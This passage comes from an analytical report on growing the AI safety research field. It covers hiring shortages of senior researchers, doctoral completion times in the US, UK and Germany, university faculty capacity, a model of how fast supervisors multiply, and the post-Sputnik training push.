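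So this standard doesn't yield a target. Kidd's aim of making the field 10 to 100 times bigger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year, is an ambition, not an estimate of need. The comparisons support the more modest claim that a few thousand more capable researchers would be useful, unless the problem is close to solved or is one that extra people can't help with.

The essay's growth calculation is more informative than its totals because it shows how much the amount of research done depends on when people join the field. If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, in five years both its size and the total work it has done will be two and a half times what they are now. At 50% a year, it will be more than seven times as big but will have done only four times as much work. That is three times as many people as at 20% growth but only 60% more research, because so many of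 them will have just started. A university that doubles its intake in the fourth of those five years will add almost nothing to the total research done by the fifth.

### Which people are short

The total also doesn't show the shortage of senior researchers, which is employers' main complaint. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and mainly found that many talented beginners were entering the field while organisations lacked senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance drops. More funding doesn't quickly remove this limit, because an organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its senior staff.

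Employers respond by becoming extremely selective. They look for people who can set their own direction and do useful work almost immediately. They put little trust in ordinary references because, as one complaint went, every professor calls their students brilliant. They rely more on having worked with the candidate or on hearing from a colleague whose judgment they know. An employer with an unfilled position may therefore turn down a graduate who has excellent marks but no such connection.

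*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, based on an earlier round of 31 interviews, sorts researchers into three types. Connectors open up new lines of research, Iterators develop existing lines through experiments, and Amplifiers manage and communicate so that others get more done. In 2024 the AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through their backlog of experiments, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff particularly wanted Amplifiers. By late 2025 Iterators were still most in demand, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

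AI tools already seem to be making experience more valuable. Senior engineers notice and correct bad design in AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and somebody has to rewrite the code later. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical tasks, and more people with research taste and the judgment to direct AI systems.

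MATS says these are impressions from interviews, and it hasn't systematically checked how well its 2024 findings held up. It also chose whom to interview and has an interest in training. But an organisation that trains newcomers has little to gain by reporting that employers can't absorb them, which makes that finding more credible.

The April 2026 review of about three years of posts on hiring reached the same conclusion. It found that young researchers had plenty of routes into the field but too few mentors. Fellowships alone were expected to produce more than 2,000 graduates that year. Research managers, who keep several projects and people on track, were especially hard to find. A good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, so some people who plan to do research might achieve more by managing it. The review relied heavily on MATS's publications, so it is only partly independent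 confirmation.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* instead argues that funding limits the field's growth, and that there are enough candidates and mentors. Both explanations could be partly right. A programme may have more willing mentors than it can pay for, while the organisations that should later employ its graduates have nobody free to supervise them. But the interviews are better evidence on what happens after training, because the interviewees do the hiring.

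Kidd and his critic also disagree about whether the beginners are any good. Kidd says that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores have all improved as MATS has grown, and that programmes can keep their standards high by rejecting more applicants. His critic thinks the typical participant has become worse, and claims that half of them could hardly explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd denies this, and thinks the critic is noticing a shift from theory towards experiments.

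The two are measuring different things, so the test scores don't settle it. Mentors who need skilled programmers will rate them highly, whether or not those programmers understand what could go wrong with advanced AI. Another commenter complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the problems that matter and replaced them with people working on easier, useless ones. If that were true, growth in headcount would be a poor measure of progress. But this is one person's opinion of other people's research, and researchers in this field often think poorly of each other's approaches.

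### What the shortage does to the case for training beginners

If experienced people are the constraint, admitting more beginners may only make beginners wait longer for guidance. Suppose a field has 100 research leads, each guides three learners for four years, and a third of those learners then become leads. The number of leads doubles in four years, growing by about 19% a year. If only one learner in ten becomes a lead, it grows by about 7% a year. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much growth depends on the share of learners who become leads. Recruiting more beginners than the leads can guide doesn't raise the growth rate, and it could lower it if leads take on too many learners to guide them well.

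Universities are in a somewhat better position than the safety organisations here, because they already employ the professors who supervise doctoral students. When a professor who hasn't supervised safety researchers before takes on a safety student, the field gains a supervisor as well as a student. This works only if the professor knows enough about safety to tell a useful problem from a merely publishable one. A doctorate is also meant to teach students to work independently, which employers expect to need more than skill at carrying out other people's experiments.

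Supporters of training have a good reply to the objection about seniority: today's beginners can become later leads. If the field stopped taking beginners because it was short of leads, the shortage would be worse in ten years. MATS ends its account of the interviews on this point, calling for researchers who can work with increasing independence and eventually mentor others.

Experienced people can also move into AI safety, although this seems to be hard. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy and law, who called the move the most complicated career change they had made. A machine learning professor who changes research topic might find it easier, since they keep the same job and already know how to supervise.

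The improvement predicted in the reply would also take time. Someone who starts a degree now has to finish it and then learn to guide others before they can help ease the shortage of leads. Until then, they add to the number of learners who need a supervisor.

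## How long it takes to train a researcher

New researchers can help only if they are ready before the deadline, so premise 3 depends on the training lag. Official statistics show how long a doctorate takes, but the lag also includes the wait to start one. It can end well before graduation because students do research while they train.

### The length of a doctorate

The most detailed figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency that tries to survey everyone who earns a research doctorate in the country. Its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile* covers the 2,595 people who earned computing doctorates in 2024. The median time to finish was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 7.0 years from the start of any graduate study, and 8.3 years from the bachelor's degree. Their median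 age was almost 31.

The 5.7 years sometimes includes time spent on a master's degree. NCSES counts from the start of the master's if the student took it at the same university in the same field, or if the doctorate required it. Otherwise it counts from the start of the doctoral programme. Nearly three quarters of the graduates had a master's, and about half of those had earned it at the same university as their doctorate. Someone who goes straight from a bachelor's degree into a doctoral programme can reasonably expect to take 5.7 years.

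Doctorates in neighbouring subjects take about as long. NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients, statistical profile* gives medians of 5.3 years for both mathematics and engineering, and 5.7 for the physical sciences. Computing doctorates aren't getting much shorter. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives medians for computing of 5.7 years in 2014, 5.8 in 2019 and 5.6 in 2024, though it groups subjects slightly differently.

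In the United Kingdom, UKRI, the main public research funder, usually funds full-time PhD students for three to four years, but some take longer to finish. At SWBio, a British bioscience programme, 86% of students submitted a thesis within four years, according to its page *PhD submission rates*. That figure excludes students who withdrew in the first year and makes allowances for illness and other interruptions. After submitting, students must pass an oral examination and often have to make corrections.

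The German research funder DFG studied 2,710 people who finished doctorates in 2018 within research groups and graduate schools it paid for. Their doctorates took a median of 51 months, and only 18% of them finished within 42 months.

| Place and subject | Length | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| US, computing | 5.7 years | median from doctoral start, 2024 graduates |
| US, physical sciences | 5.7 years | median from doctoral start, 2024 graduates |
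| US, engineering | 5.3 years | median from doctoral start, 2024 graduates |
| US, mathematics and statistics | 5.3 years | median from doctoral start, 2024 graduates |
| UK, all subjects | 3 to 4 years | usual length of UKRI funding |
| Germany, all subjects | 4.25 years | median in DFG-funded groups, 2018 graduates |

A European doctorate is quicker than an American one mainly for someone who already has a master's. European doctorates look more than a year faster, but German students normally take a master's before they start, while many Americans do the equivalent courses during the doctorate. Europe therefore doesn't necessarily turn a school-leaver into a researcher sooner. The median age at doctorate in electrical and information engineering in Germany was 31.4 in 2018, according to BuWiN's *Durchschnittsalter (Median) bei Abschluss der Promotion 2018 in ausgewählten Fächern*. American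 engineers who finished in 2024 had a median age of 30.1.

These medians cover only students who finished, and many don't. Times Higher Education's *PhD completion rates, 2013* (2013) reported a projection by England's funding council that 72.9% of British and EU students who began full-time doctorates in 2010–11 would earn a degree within seven years. That figure is old and covers all subjects, but a more recent one from a single centre is similar. WISE CDT's *Completion Rates* shows that by December 2024 this British centre for engineers and scientists who work on water had produced 58 doctorates, while 19 students had withdrawn. A university that adds 100 places should therefore expect fewer than 80 additional doctorates. Some students who leave will still have done useful research, and some will leave to join a safety organisation.

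### A calendar for one student and one programme

A student who applies for a doctorate in December 2026 would enrol in autumn 2027. In Britain, with four years of funding, the student would finish in about autumn 2031. In the United States, a student at the median pace would finish around the start of 2033 in mathematics or engineering, and around the middle of that year in computing. The time from application to degree would be nearly five years in Britain and more than six in the United States, so the six-year lag assumed at the start of this report was about right for the whole degree.

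Missing an application deadline can delay a researcher's training by a year. Many American departments accept applications only once a year, around December, so someone who decides to apply in January 2027 may have to wait until autumn 2028 to enrol, rather than autumn 2027. Applicants who fail to get a place face the same wait. CRA, an association of North American computing departments, found that international applications to the doctoral programmes it surveyed rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025. Some of that increase may come from people applying to more universities, but unless places grew as fast, more applicants now need a second attempt.

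A new programme takes longer because somebody has to design it, get it approved and find money for it before anyone can apply. For example, UKRI planned to announce the winners of a *Doctoral Focal Award* in environmental research at the end of September 2026, but their first students can't start until October 2027. Each programme admits students in three yearly intakes.

If a group that starts planning an AI safety programme now wins funding by September 2027, and the interval between funding and first intake is the same, its first students would start in October 2028. If each student takes four years, the first intake would finish in 2032 and the third in 2034. In the United States, the first computing doctorates would come around mid-2034. This timeline is optimistic because it allows less than a year to write a proposal, find a funder willing to consider it, and win the funding.

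A minority of computing graduates then take a postdoctoral post. According to NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, 19.6% of the 2024 graduates who reported their plans had a definite postdoctoral post, while 56.5% had a definite job. NCSES also found that postdoctoral posts' share of definite commitments rose that year by 6 to 8 percentage points in computing and two other fields. A safety organisation may hire a new PhD graduate directly, but a university that wants more professors to supervise safety students will often have to wait through a postdoc as well, which the last row of the calendar assumes lasts two years.

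| | UK student | US computing student | New UK programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application or funding decision | December 2026 | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| Enrolment | autumn 2027 | autumn 2027 | October 2028 to October 2030 |
| Doctorate | about 2031 | about mid-2033 | 2032 to 2034 |
| End of a postdoc | about 2033 | about mid-2035 | 2034 to 2036 |

Expanding undergraduate education is much slower. Someone who begins a four-year American bachelor's degree in autumn 2027 and then takes the median 8.3 years to earn a computing doctorate will finish in late 2039. The median includes any years spent working between degrees, but even a student who took no break would be unlikely to finish before about 2036.

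### The first useful research

If the deadline is 2030, none of the students in the calendar will graduate in time. Some could still contribute before then, because doctoral students spend most of their time on research. Stephen Casper, for example, worked on AI safety during his doctorate. A degree in an unrelated field, or one meant mainly to build skills, delays a student's first contribution much more.

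The official figures record when people graduate, which doesn't show when they first do useful work. In many well-run research groups, new doctoral students begin on projects that older students or postdocs lead. Testing one idea can easily take six months, and a paper can take up to a year. On a rough schedule, a student who enrols in autumn 2027 and joins a project in January 2028 might have results between July 2028 and January 2029, about two years after applying. Hobbhahn estimates that publishing at a conference adds at least three months, but students can post a paper online as soon as they finish it.

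This schedule assumes that the first project works and that the older student is already working on safety. It could be a year longer if the first idea fails, or shorter for someone who arrives with research experience. If nobody in the group works on safety, the newcomer may spend the first year or two on other subjects before being free to choose.

Even then, the paper may not be useful. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who began a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit, argues that very few academic papers affect anything outside academia. Many address problems that don't matter in practice, and others never reach the people who could use them. People inside a company learn which safety problems are urgent and can apply their own solutions, whereas academics often have to guess which problems are urgent. This is one person's impression, and the essay makes an exception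 for fundamental research, which companies may not use until someone builds on it.

Some kinds of research suit students better than others. Academics have less computing power than companies and little or no access to the internals of the most advanced models. One commenter on the essay called this a medium-sized problem. Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a bigger budget must then test it at full scale. Interpretability, theory, benchmarks and attempts to make models misbehave depend less on large budgets. Testing models especially suits a student worried about an early deadline, because companies can also act on the results quickly.

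### What the years are supposed to teach

It takes two years to train someone to carry out part of another person's project. The field has a greater shortage of research leads, who take longer to train. Adam Gleave, who co-founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that it takes about five years. He thinks a doctorate should be the default for people who want to lead research, because the usual alternatives are worse at teaching them to come up with ideas and pick out the good ones.

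Gleave's main reason is feedback. A researcher working alone may need six months to find out that an idea was bad, while an experienced supervisor can often see it at once. A student who brings an idea every week gets feedback about 25 times as often. The student also hears the supervisor's reasons, and can learn to predict how several good researchers would judge a proposal. A supervisor's guess is less reliable than an experiment, and a student could learn the supervisor's mistakes as well as their good judgment. Gleave expects students to end up disagreeing with their supervisors on many points, and he regards this as a sign that they are becoming research leads.

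A doctorate gives students several years of funding and, under a relaxed supervisor, enough freedom to try two or more ambitious lines of research. Supervisors want their students to succeed because other academics judge supervisors by how well their students do.

Gleave compares this with two other routes. Independent researchers are free to choose their own questions but usually have no mentor, and he thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Research engineers at companies become good at running experiments, often faster than doctoral students, but their managers tend to choose the questions. Many safety nonprofits also have fixed research plans, and their staff may be too junior to teach newcomers well.

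He adds, however, that most people who contribute to AI safety don't need a doctorate, including the engineers, managers and communicators the field depends on. In his view, a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. They have to learn that elsewhere unless the people around them care about the subject. He also thinks an engineering job at a leading safety nonprofit is probably better than a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. He finds a doctorate unattractive for anyone who expects transformative AI within five years.

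*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is much more critical of the supervision. Students often work alone, may see their supervisor only once a week, and may have a supervisor who isn't an expert in their topic. They can wait months or years to learn whether a project succeeded. In a company or nonprofit they would see a manager more often and learn from a team. Some students also lack the freedom that Gleave values, because a professor has hired them for a particular grant.

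Gleave considers a weekly meeting with a supervisor much better than working alone, while the essay treats it as a poor substitute for a team. These views can both be right because they compare the meeting with different alternatives. The essay also ranks a great mentor above the type of employer, and Gleave says it matters enormously which researchers surround the student. Someone choosing between two offers should probably give more weight to the mentors than to whether one of the offers comes with a degree.

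They disagree more about the commitment. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* warns that three to seven years is a long time to be locked in if AI may advance quickly. But it advises students to treat the doctorate as a trial and quit if it goes badly, as its author did. A student willing to leave after two years risks much less than the full length suggests, although the essay admits that quitting is emotionally hard. Both sides acknowledge that doctoral students often have poor mental health, which is bad in itself and can slow their research. Gleave suspects that mental health is no better among independent researchers and people at some safety nonprofits.

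The credential seems to matter little in machine learning. According to the essay, the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Professors do need a doctorate, though, and having one can add credibility in policy work. A doctorate also does build research taste, according to the essay, and may be the best option available to someone who can't get a safety job. Someone who takes a job at a safety organisation probably displaces another person who cares about safety, whereas someone who takes a doctoral place might displace a person who doesn't.

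One reader of Gleave's argument objected more harshly that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid research groups like that. But he said that even an ordinary doctorate builds basic habits, such as comparing a new method with a simple one, repeating an experiment with different random starting points, and reporting how uncertain the result is. He often finds these habits missing from safety research by people with neither a doctorate nor close guidance from an experienced researcher.

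### What would settle the dispute

A doctorate is worthwhile if it improves a person's later research enough to make up for the years it takes. Another reader suggested that it might plausibly triple the quality of that research, though nobody in the exchange offered a measurement to support this. With ten years until a known deadline, five years of training leave five for research, so the quality has to double to make up for the lost time. With seven years left, it has to reach three and a half times its original level, and with twenty years it has to rise by only a third. These figures assume that the training years produce nothing, so they are too high for students who do safety research during the degree.

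Gleave observes that most research leads at AI companies seem to have doctorates. Even if the doctorate taught them nothing, this could be because universities admitted the people most likely to succeed anyway. He accepts that admissions may explain much of the success he has seen among people with weak supervisors. The two interpretability leads without graduate degrees show that another route is possible, but two cases are too few to tell how often it works.

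Better evidence would come from comparing people who were about equally promising at the start, such as applicants a department narrowly admitted and those it narrowly rejected. Researchers could have reviewers rate the two groups' later research plans without knowing which group each plan came from, and could count how many people in each group went on to lead a team. Neither Gleave nor *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* makes such a comparison.

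If such a study followed students who enrol in 2027, it would produce few results on American graduates before 2033. Departments could get an answer much sooner by using old admissions records to trace the people they narrowly accepted or rejected in, say, 2018. Few of those applicants would have been planning to work on AI safety, but the study could still show whether a doctorate makes people better at choosing research problems.

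## How fast universities can add places

Each extra doctoral place needs money for the student and a professor with time to supervise. If universities can't find both quickly, premise 3 fails for most people who want to train, however short the doctorate becomes.

### Record doctorates, smaller intakes

The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that 109 American and Canadian departments awarded 2,198 computing doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year. The figure comes from the association's yearly Taulbee survey, and the true total is higher because many departments don't reply. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate at 73% of American institutions.

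The number of computer science doctorates has grown fast. In the 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, it rose from 897 to 1,351, or about 8.5% a year, including a 16% rise in the last year.

But those graduates mostly belong to the large intakes of the early 2020s, and departments have since taken in fewer students. The same 63 departments enrolled 1,714 new computer science doctoral students in 2021 and 1,446 in 2025. The 2025 intake was 15% smaller than the 2024 one. In a wider group of 119 departments, new doctoral students across all of computing fell from 3,419 to 2,982 in one year, according to the *Taulbee Survey 2025* from the Computing Research Association (CRA). CRA expects fewer doctorates in the early 2030s as a result. Universities can do little about that now, because most of the Americans and Canadians who will graduate in 2031 have already enrolled.

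Only some of these graduates specialise in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses CRA's data to count 442 new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, up from 362 in 2022. That count leaves out graduates whose jobs CRA doesn't know, who made up more than a quarter of American graduates in the 2025 survey. If the share was similar in 2024, the real number was probably above 600. A much looser definition, which includes subjects such as applied mathematics, gives about 6,000 for the United States alone. Someone with a doctorate in applied mathematics may suit some safety problems, so the narrow count understates how many people could do the work.

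Universities outside the United States also award many doctorates in information and communication technology. In 2023, according to Stanford HAI, British universities awarded 1,218 and German universities 1,004, compared with 2,874 in the United States. The American total grew by 4% from the previous year and the British total by 5%, while the German total didn't grow. The comparison leaves out China and India.

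Departments have plenty of applicants. For 2025 they reported about 47,000 applications and made just under 6,000 offers, roughly one for every eight applications, though many people apply to several departments. International applications have surged, and domestic applications to the departments that CRA follows rose by 44% in three years.

### Too few professors or too few posts

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied whether American universities had enough staff to teach AI, using computing departments as a stand-in. Between 2011 and 2020, enrolment in the departments that answered the Computing Research Association's survey tripled to about 182,000, while faculty grew by 43%. Much of the faculty growth came from hiring teaching professors, who mainly help with bachelor's and master's students. Tenure-track faculty, who supervise most doctorates, grew by only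 27%.

In 2018 more than 90% of the departments that responded to a CRA survey said they had too few faculty, and many limited access to their courses. Swarthmore College held a lottery for places. These restrictions mostly affected undergraduates, but crowded courses affect doctoral training too, because they leave professors less time for research and for their research students.

In late 2021, CSET used publications at leading AI conferences to estimate that at least 900 tenure-track professors in the United States could supervise a doctorate in AI.

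CSET found little evidence that companies hiring professors away was the main cause, although many people in government and industry blame them for it. Of the professors who left their posts each year since 2003, between 11% and 18% had gone to industry, and that share had not clearly risen. In a 2020 survey, 32% of departments had lost faculty to industry, but 38% had hired someone from it.

New graduates were also still choosing academic jobs. The share who did so had fallen a long way, but the number had stayed between about 170 and 260 a year since 2000. In a 2020 survey of AI doctoral students, 71% were interested in a research career at a university, although 90% were interested in one at a company.

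CSET thought it more likely that universities had created too few posts for computing professors than that companies had taken most of the candidates. Its best evidence is that after about 2012, when companies began to invest heavily in AI, departments still filled 70% to 80% of their tenure-track openings within a year, and they did better in AI than in computing generally. Computing professors cost more than history professors, and a university with a fixed budget has to take the money from another department. Student interest in computing has also collapsed before, so a university that hires many permanent professors during a boom may later have too many.

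CSET didn't claim to have proved this, and it pointed out a weakness in the hiring figures. If two universities each hire a professor from the other, both searches count as successes, but the total number of supervisors hasn't changed. The figures also can't show how many graduates would have applied for academic posts if company salaries had been lower.

More recent data mostly agree with CSET. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, only 7.5% of the faculty losses departments reported for 2025 were moves to industry, while 39% were retirements and 38% were moves to other universities. Departments filled 78% of their openings for assistant professors, the usual first tenure-track post. Of the departments that failed to fill a post of any kind, 46% said candidates had turned down their offers, and 21% said they hadn't found anyone suitable. Refusals are hard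 to interpret, because a candidate may have preferred another university or a company.

The trend in 2025 was worse than anything in CSET's study. In the 89 departments that CRA follows, the numbers of assistant, associate and full professors all fell in the same year for the first time since the series began in 2020. The total fell by about 5%, to 12% above its 2020 level. Over the same five years, the number of computer science doctorates rose by half in a similar group of departments. Departments say they plan to have 11.5% more assistant professors next year, but some of the new hires will come from other universities, as about a third did in 2025.

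### Courses without supervisors

Universities can create courses much faster than they can add supervisors. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, used software to search the websites of 569 institutions, which produce 86% of US computer science graduates. They checked the results by hand and found that 249 institutions offered at least one undergraduate AI programme. Their map listed 62 AI majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 in April. An earlier Stanford count, based on graduation records, found only 19 universities with an AI bachelor's degree in 2023. Some of the difference comes from the method, but most of these degrees are probably new.

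Universities usually take one to two years to approve a new degree. A concentration, a set of AI courses within an existing degree, avoids much of that process and was the most common kind of AI programme on the map.

Universities can start AI majors quickly, in part because these programmes need little new teaching. The average AI major requires about 18 credits of AI-specific courses out of 120 for the whole degree, and one major requires only three. The rest is mostly computing, mathematics and general education that the university already teaches. A department can therefore launch an AI major with its existing staff and a few extra courses. Adding doctoral supervisors is slower, because each one takes many years to train and the university then has to create or free up a post.

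Staff shortages also limit undergraduate courses. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) cites a CRA survey in which 95% of responding departments named a lack of available faculty as the top obstacle to teaching more AI. Only 56 of the 149 departments replied, and those with the worst shortages may have been more likely to reply.

The new AI majors do not amount to safety training. More than a third of the majors that Muzny and colleagues analysed require a course on AI ethics, as do just under a quarter of the minors, but such a course may cover bias or privacy without covering how to stop an AI system from deceiving its users. A single course in AI safety can still be useful, because one lecturer can introduce a hundred students to the subject in a term and some may go on to a doctorate. But if nobody can supervise them, the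 course only adds to the number of students waiting for a supervisor.

### How fast supervisors can multiply

Suppose each supervisor takes k new students a year. A share f of those students become supervisors themselves, L years after they start, and existing supervisors leave at a rate d. If the number of supervisors grows at a steady rate r, then

r = f·k·e^(−rL) − d

The product f·k is the number of future supervisors that each current supervisor takes on per year. The term e^(−rL) reduces it because the people who become supervisors today started L years ago, when there were fewer supervisors to teach them. Subtracting d accounts for the people who leave.

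Since r appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. Suppose each supervisor takes one new student a year, a tenth of those students become supervisors after seven years, and 3% of supervisors leave each year. Trying r = 0.04 gives about 0.046 on the right-hand side, so the guess is a little low. The two sides match at about 0.044, or growth of roughly 4% a year.

The table changes one or more of these values at a time and keeps d at 0.03. All of the values are illustrative.

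| Students per supervisor a year (k) | Share who become supervisors (f) | Years to become one (L) | Growth rate (r) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 7 | 4% | 16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5% | 14 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 7 | 8% | 8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 7 | 11% | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 27% | 2.5 |

The rates compound continuously, which makes little difference except in the last row, where a rate of 27% gives about 32% more supervisors after a year. That row resembles a short mentored programme for people who already have most of the skills they need.

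Cutting two years off the training barely changes the growth rate, while tripling the share of students who become supervisors more than doubles it. A university that wants the field to keep growing should therefore care more about whether its graduates can and do become supervisors than about how quickly they finish. But if the deadline is in the early 2030s, saving two years could make the difference in whether a student's own research is done in time.

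CRA's figures suggest that even the first row is optimistic for universities. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor. If three quarters of students finish, each professor takes on about 0.6 new students a year. Departments filled 303 assistant professorships in 2025, and about 55% of the hires whose origin CRA recorded came straight from a doctorate or a postdoc. That is about one such hire for every 13 doctorates, which makes f about 0.06 after allowing for students who drop out.

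The assumption about departures looks reasonable. The median department lost two faculty in 2025, when the average department had about 50, and many of those who left only moved to another university. With these values, the number of supervisors would grow by less than 1% a year. But the number of tenure-track faculty in the departments that CRA follows grew by a little over 2% a year between 2020 and 2025, presumably because the departments also hired people from abroad and from industry.

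The share of graduates who become professors may be low because universities have few posts, rather than because few graduates are good enough. If CSET is right about this, the equation should not treat that share, f, as fixed. When the number of posts stays the same, doubling the number of students halves the share who can become professors, and the number of supervisors grows no faster than before. Funding student places without funding posts therefore produces only a one-time increase in researchers.

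The equation also describes long-run growth. A student who starts in 2027 and needs seven years to become a supervisor can't take students until 2034. Before then, the number of supervisors depends on people already in training and people who come from elsewhere.

The model's most important omission is those people from elsewhere. Suppose 100 professors supervise safety doctorates today (nobody has a good count). At 4% annual growth, there would be about four more next year. If 5% of the 900 professors whom CSET counted switched to safety, that would add 45, and each could offer a place in the next round of admissions. The supply of willing professors will eventually run out, but recruiting them is the only way to increase the number of university supervisors much before the early 2030s.

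A professor who switches to safety from another topic may supervise badly at first, and has to give up other research to make room. Joint supervision with an experienced safety researcher at a company or nonprofit would help, although those people are also scarce. The model also leaves out the senior doctoral students and postdocs who guide newcomers, so that a professor can take more students than their own hours would allow.

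### Doctoral places for safety

A few universities have built programmes specifically for AI safety. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes SAINTS as Britain's first multidisciplinary doctoral programme devoted solely to the subject. *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) announced the opening of applications in December 2023, and York planned for the first students to start in the 2024–25 academic year. York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* lists the degree as four years full time, so the first doctorates should come in about 2028.

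SAINTS defines AI safety more broadly than many organisations in the field do. Its students work on how to show that increasingly autonomous systems stay safe for as long as they are in use, and the programme draws on law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as computing. In May 2025 the university advertised a place for a law graduate (*UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Some graduates will therefore do governance or legal work, and others will study machines such as self-driving vehicles. This work may be valuable, but the programme won't supply many of the experimental researchers whom employers told MATS they wanted.

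An older British centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, also has UKRI money and offers a four-year doctorate in methods for making AI safe and trustworthy. It concentrates on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down a system's knowledge and rules in an explicit language, according to its paper *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI*. People can check such rules, and sometimes prove that the system obeys them. Today's most capable models learn from data and contain no such list of rules, so these methods are hard to apply to them. Matt MacDermott co-wrote a paper that won a best paper award at a 2023 conference while he was still a student at the centre.

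Meroño Peñuela told prospective applicants that the centre would fund about 12 students to start in September 2022. It has since welcomed its fifth cohort. Five cohorts of that size would total about 60 students.

Students are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. York's advertisement listed funding of £20,780. If that is the yearly stipend, stipends for 12 students would total about £1 million over four years, not counting fees, computing and supervisors' time. A donor who funded these students would still have to find a university with enough qualified professors.

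Other money goes to particular people in ordinary departments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, offers fellowships to doctoral students who work on preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster. Governments and charitable foundations also give professors grants that can pay for students. Neither kind of funding necessarily adds a place, because the department might have paid for the same student anyway. A fellowship can still add a safety researcher if the student would otherwise have been paid from a grant to work on another subject. A grant can do more if it leads a professor to switch to safety research.

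Any estimate of the combined output is rough and rests on guesses. If SAINTS also takes about 12 students a year, and three quarters of the students at both British centres finish, the two centres would together produce about 18 doctorates a year. If between 2% and 10% of the roughly 600 people who earn AI doctorates in the United States and Canada each year write their theses on safety, including those with fellowships or safety grants, that would add another 12 to 60. The total would be about 30 to 80 doctorates a year, not counting continental Europe, Asia, or anybody in Britain outside the two centres.

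The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of ordinary doctorates concern safety. Even the top of the range is small compared with the few thousand extra researchers that a larger field might use. Raising the share of American and Canadian AI theses that are about safety by two percentage points would add 12 doctorates a year, more than a new centre the size of SAINTS would produce.

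### The fall in American admissions

The general fall in new doctoral students in the United States could easily cancel out what the dedicated programmes add. The departments in CRA's comparison, a few of which are Canadian, took 437 fewer new doctoral students in 2025 than in 2024. Most of those students would never have worked on safety, but if 5% would have, the field lost about 22 future researchers from one year's admissions, nearly as many as two dedicated programmes would add with intakes of 12 each.

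Politics probably accounts for some of the fall. Federal research money pays many doctoral students and, as CSET notes, helps universities hire professors. In a 2025 survey about hiring computing faculty, 34% of respondents said that uncertainty over federal funding agencies had affected their search moderately or significantly. A department that doesn't know whether a grant will continue has good reason not to promise a student five years of funding.

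The government has also revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students from coming, and Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall further. About 55% of people who earned doctorates in AI software and related subjects in 2024 were not American residents.

However, visa problems don't seem to explain most of the drop in 2025. International and domestic students each took up about half of their doctoral offers. If the government had refused visas to a large share of the international students with offers, their rate should have been clearly lower. Departments may have made fewer offers to foreign applicants because they expected visa problems, but these figures can't show that.

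Total enrolment in master's programmes has fallen much more, by 25% in a single year. This could free professors' time for doctoral students. But many departments depend on master's fees, especially those paid by students from abroad, and a department that has just lost a quarter of its master's students may be unable to hire.

The fall in admissions also gives funders an opportunity in 2027. The number of new doctoral students fell by about 13% in 2025, while the number of tenure-track faculty fell by only about 5%, so some professors should soon have room in their groups. They may not have it yet, since total doctoral enrolment fell by just 2%, but they should as the large intakes of the early 2020s graduate. Paying such a professor to take a safety student in autumn 2027 would not require a new degree or a new post.

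## What earlier drives to train scientists achieved

The United States has twice spent heavily to train more scientists quickly, first after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and again when Congress doubled the medical research budget between 1998 and 2003. Universities produced more doctorates both times, but the extra graduates took roughly four to six years to appear, and many began looking for work after funding had stopped growing. A much smaller scheme for computer security specialists avoided some of these problems by tying each scholarship to a job.

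### After Sputnik

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, convinced many Americans that their country was short of scientists. In September 1958 President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans, school teaching in science and languages, and graduate fellowships. The fellowships, which resembled what supporters of safety training want now, lasted three years, went to students in new or enlarged doctoral programmes, and came with a payment to the university. Congress gave preference to students who hoped to teach in higher education, so it was also trying to produce future supervisors.

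The act allowed for only 1,000 new fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three, too few to explain what followed. According to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009), federal spending on research and development (R&D) also rose hugely between 1956 and 1962. The paper attributes this rise to Sputnik, although by its own dates the rise began before the launch. The number of college students was growing too.

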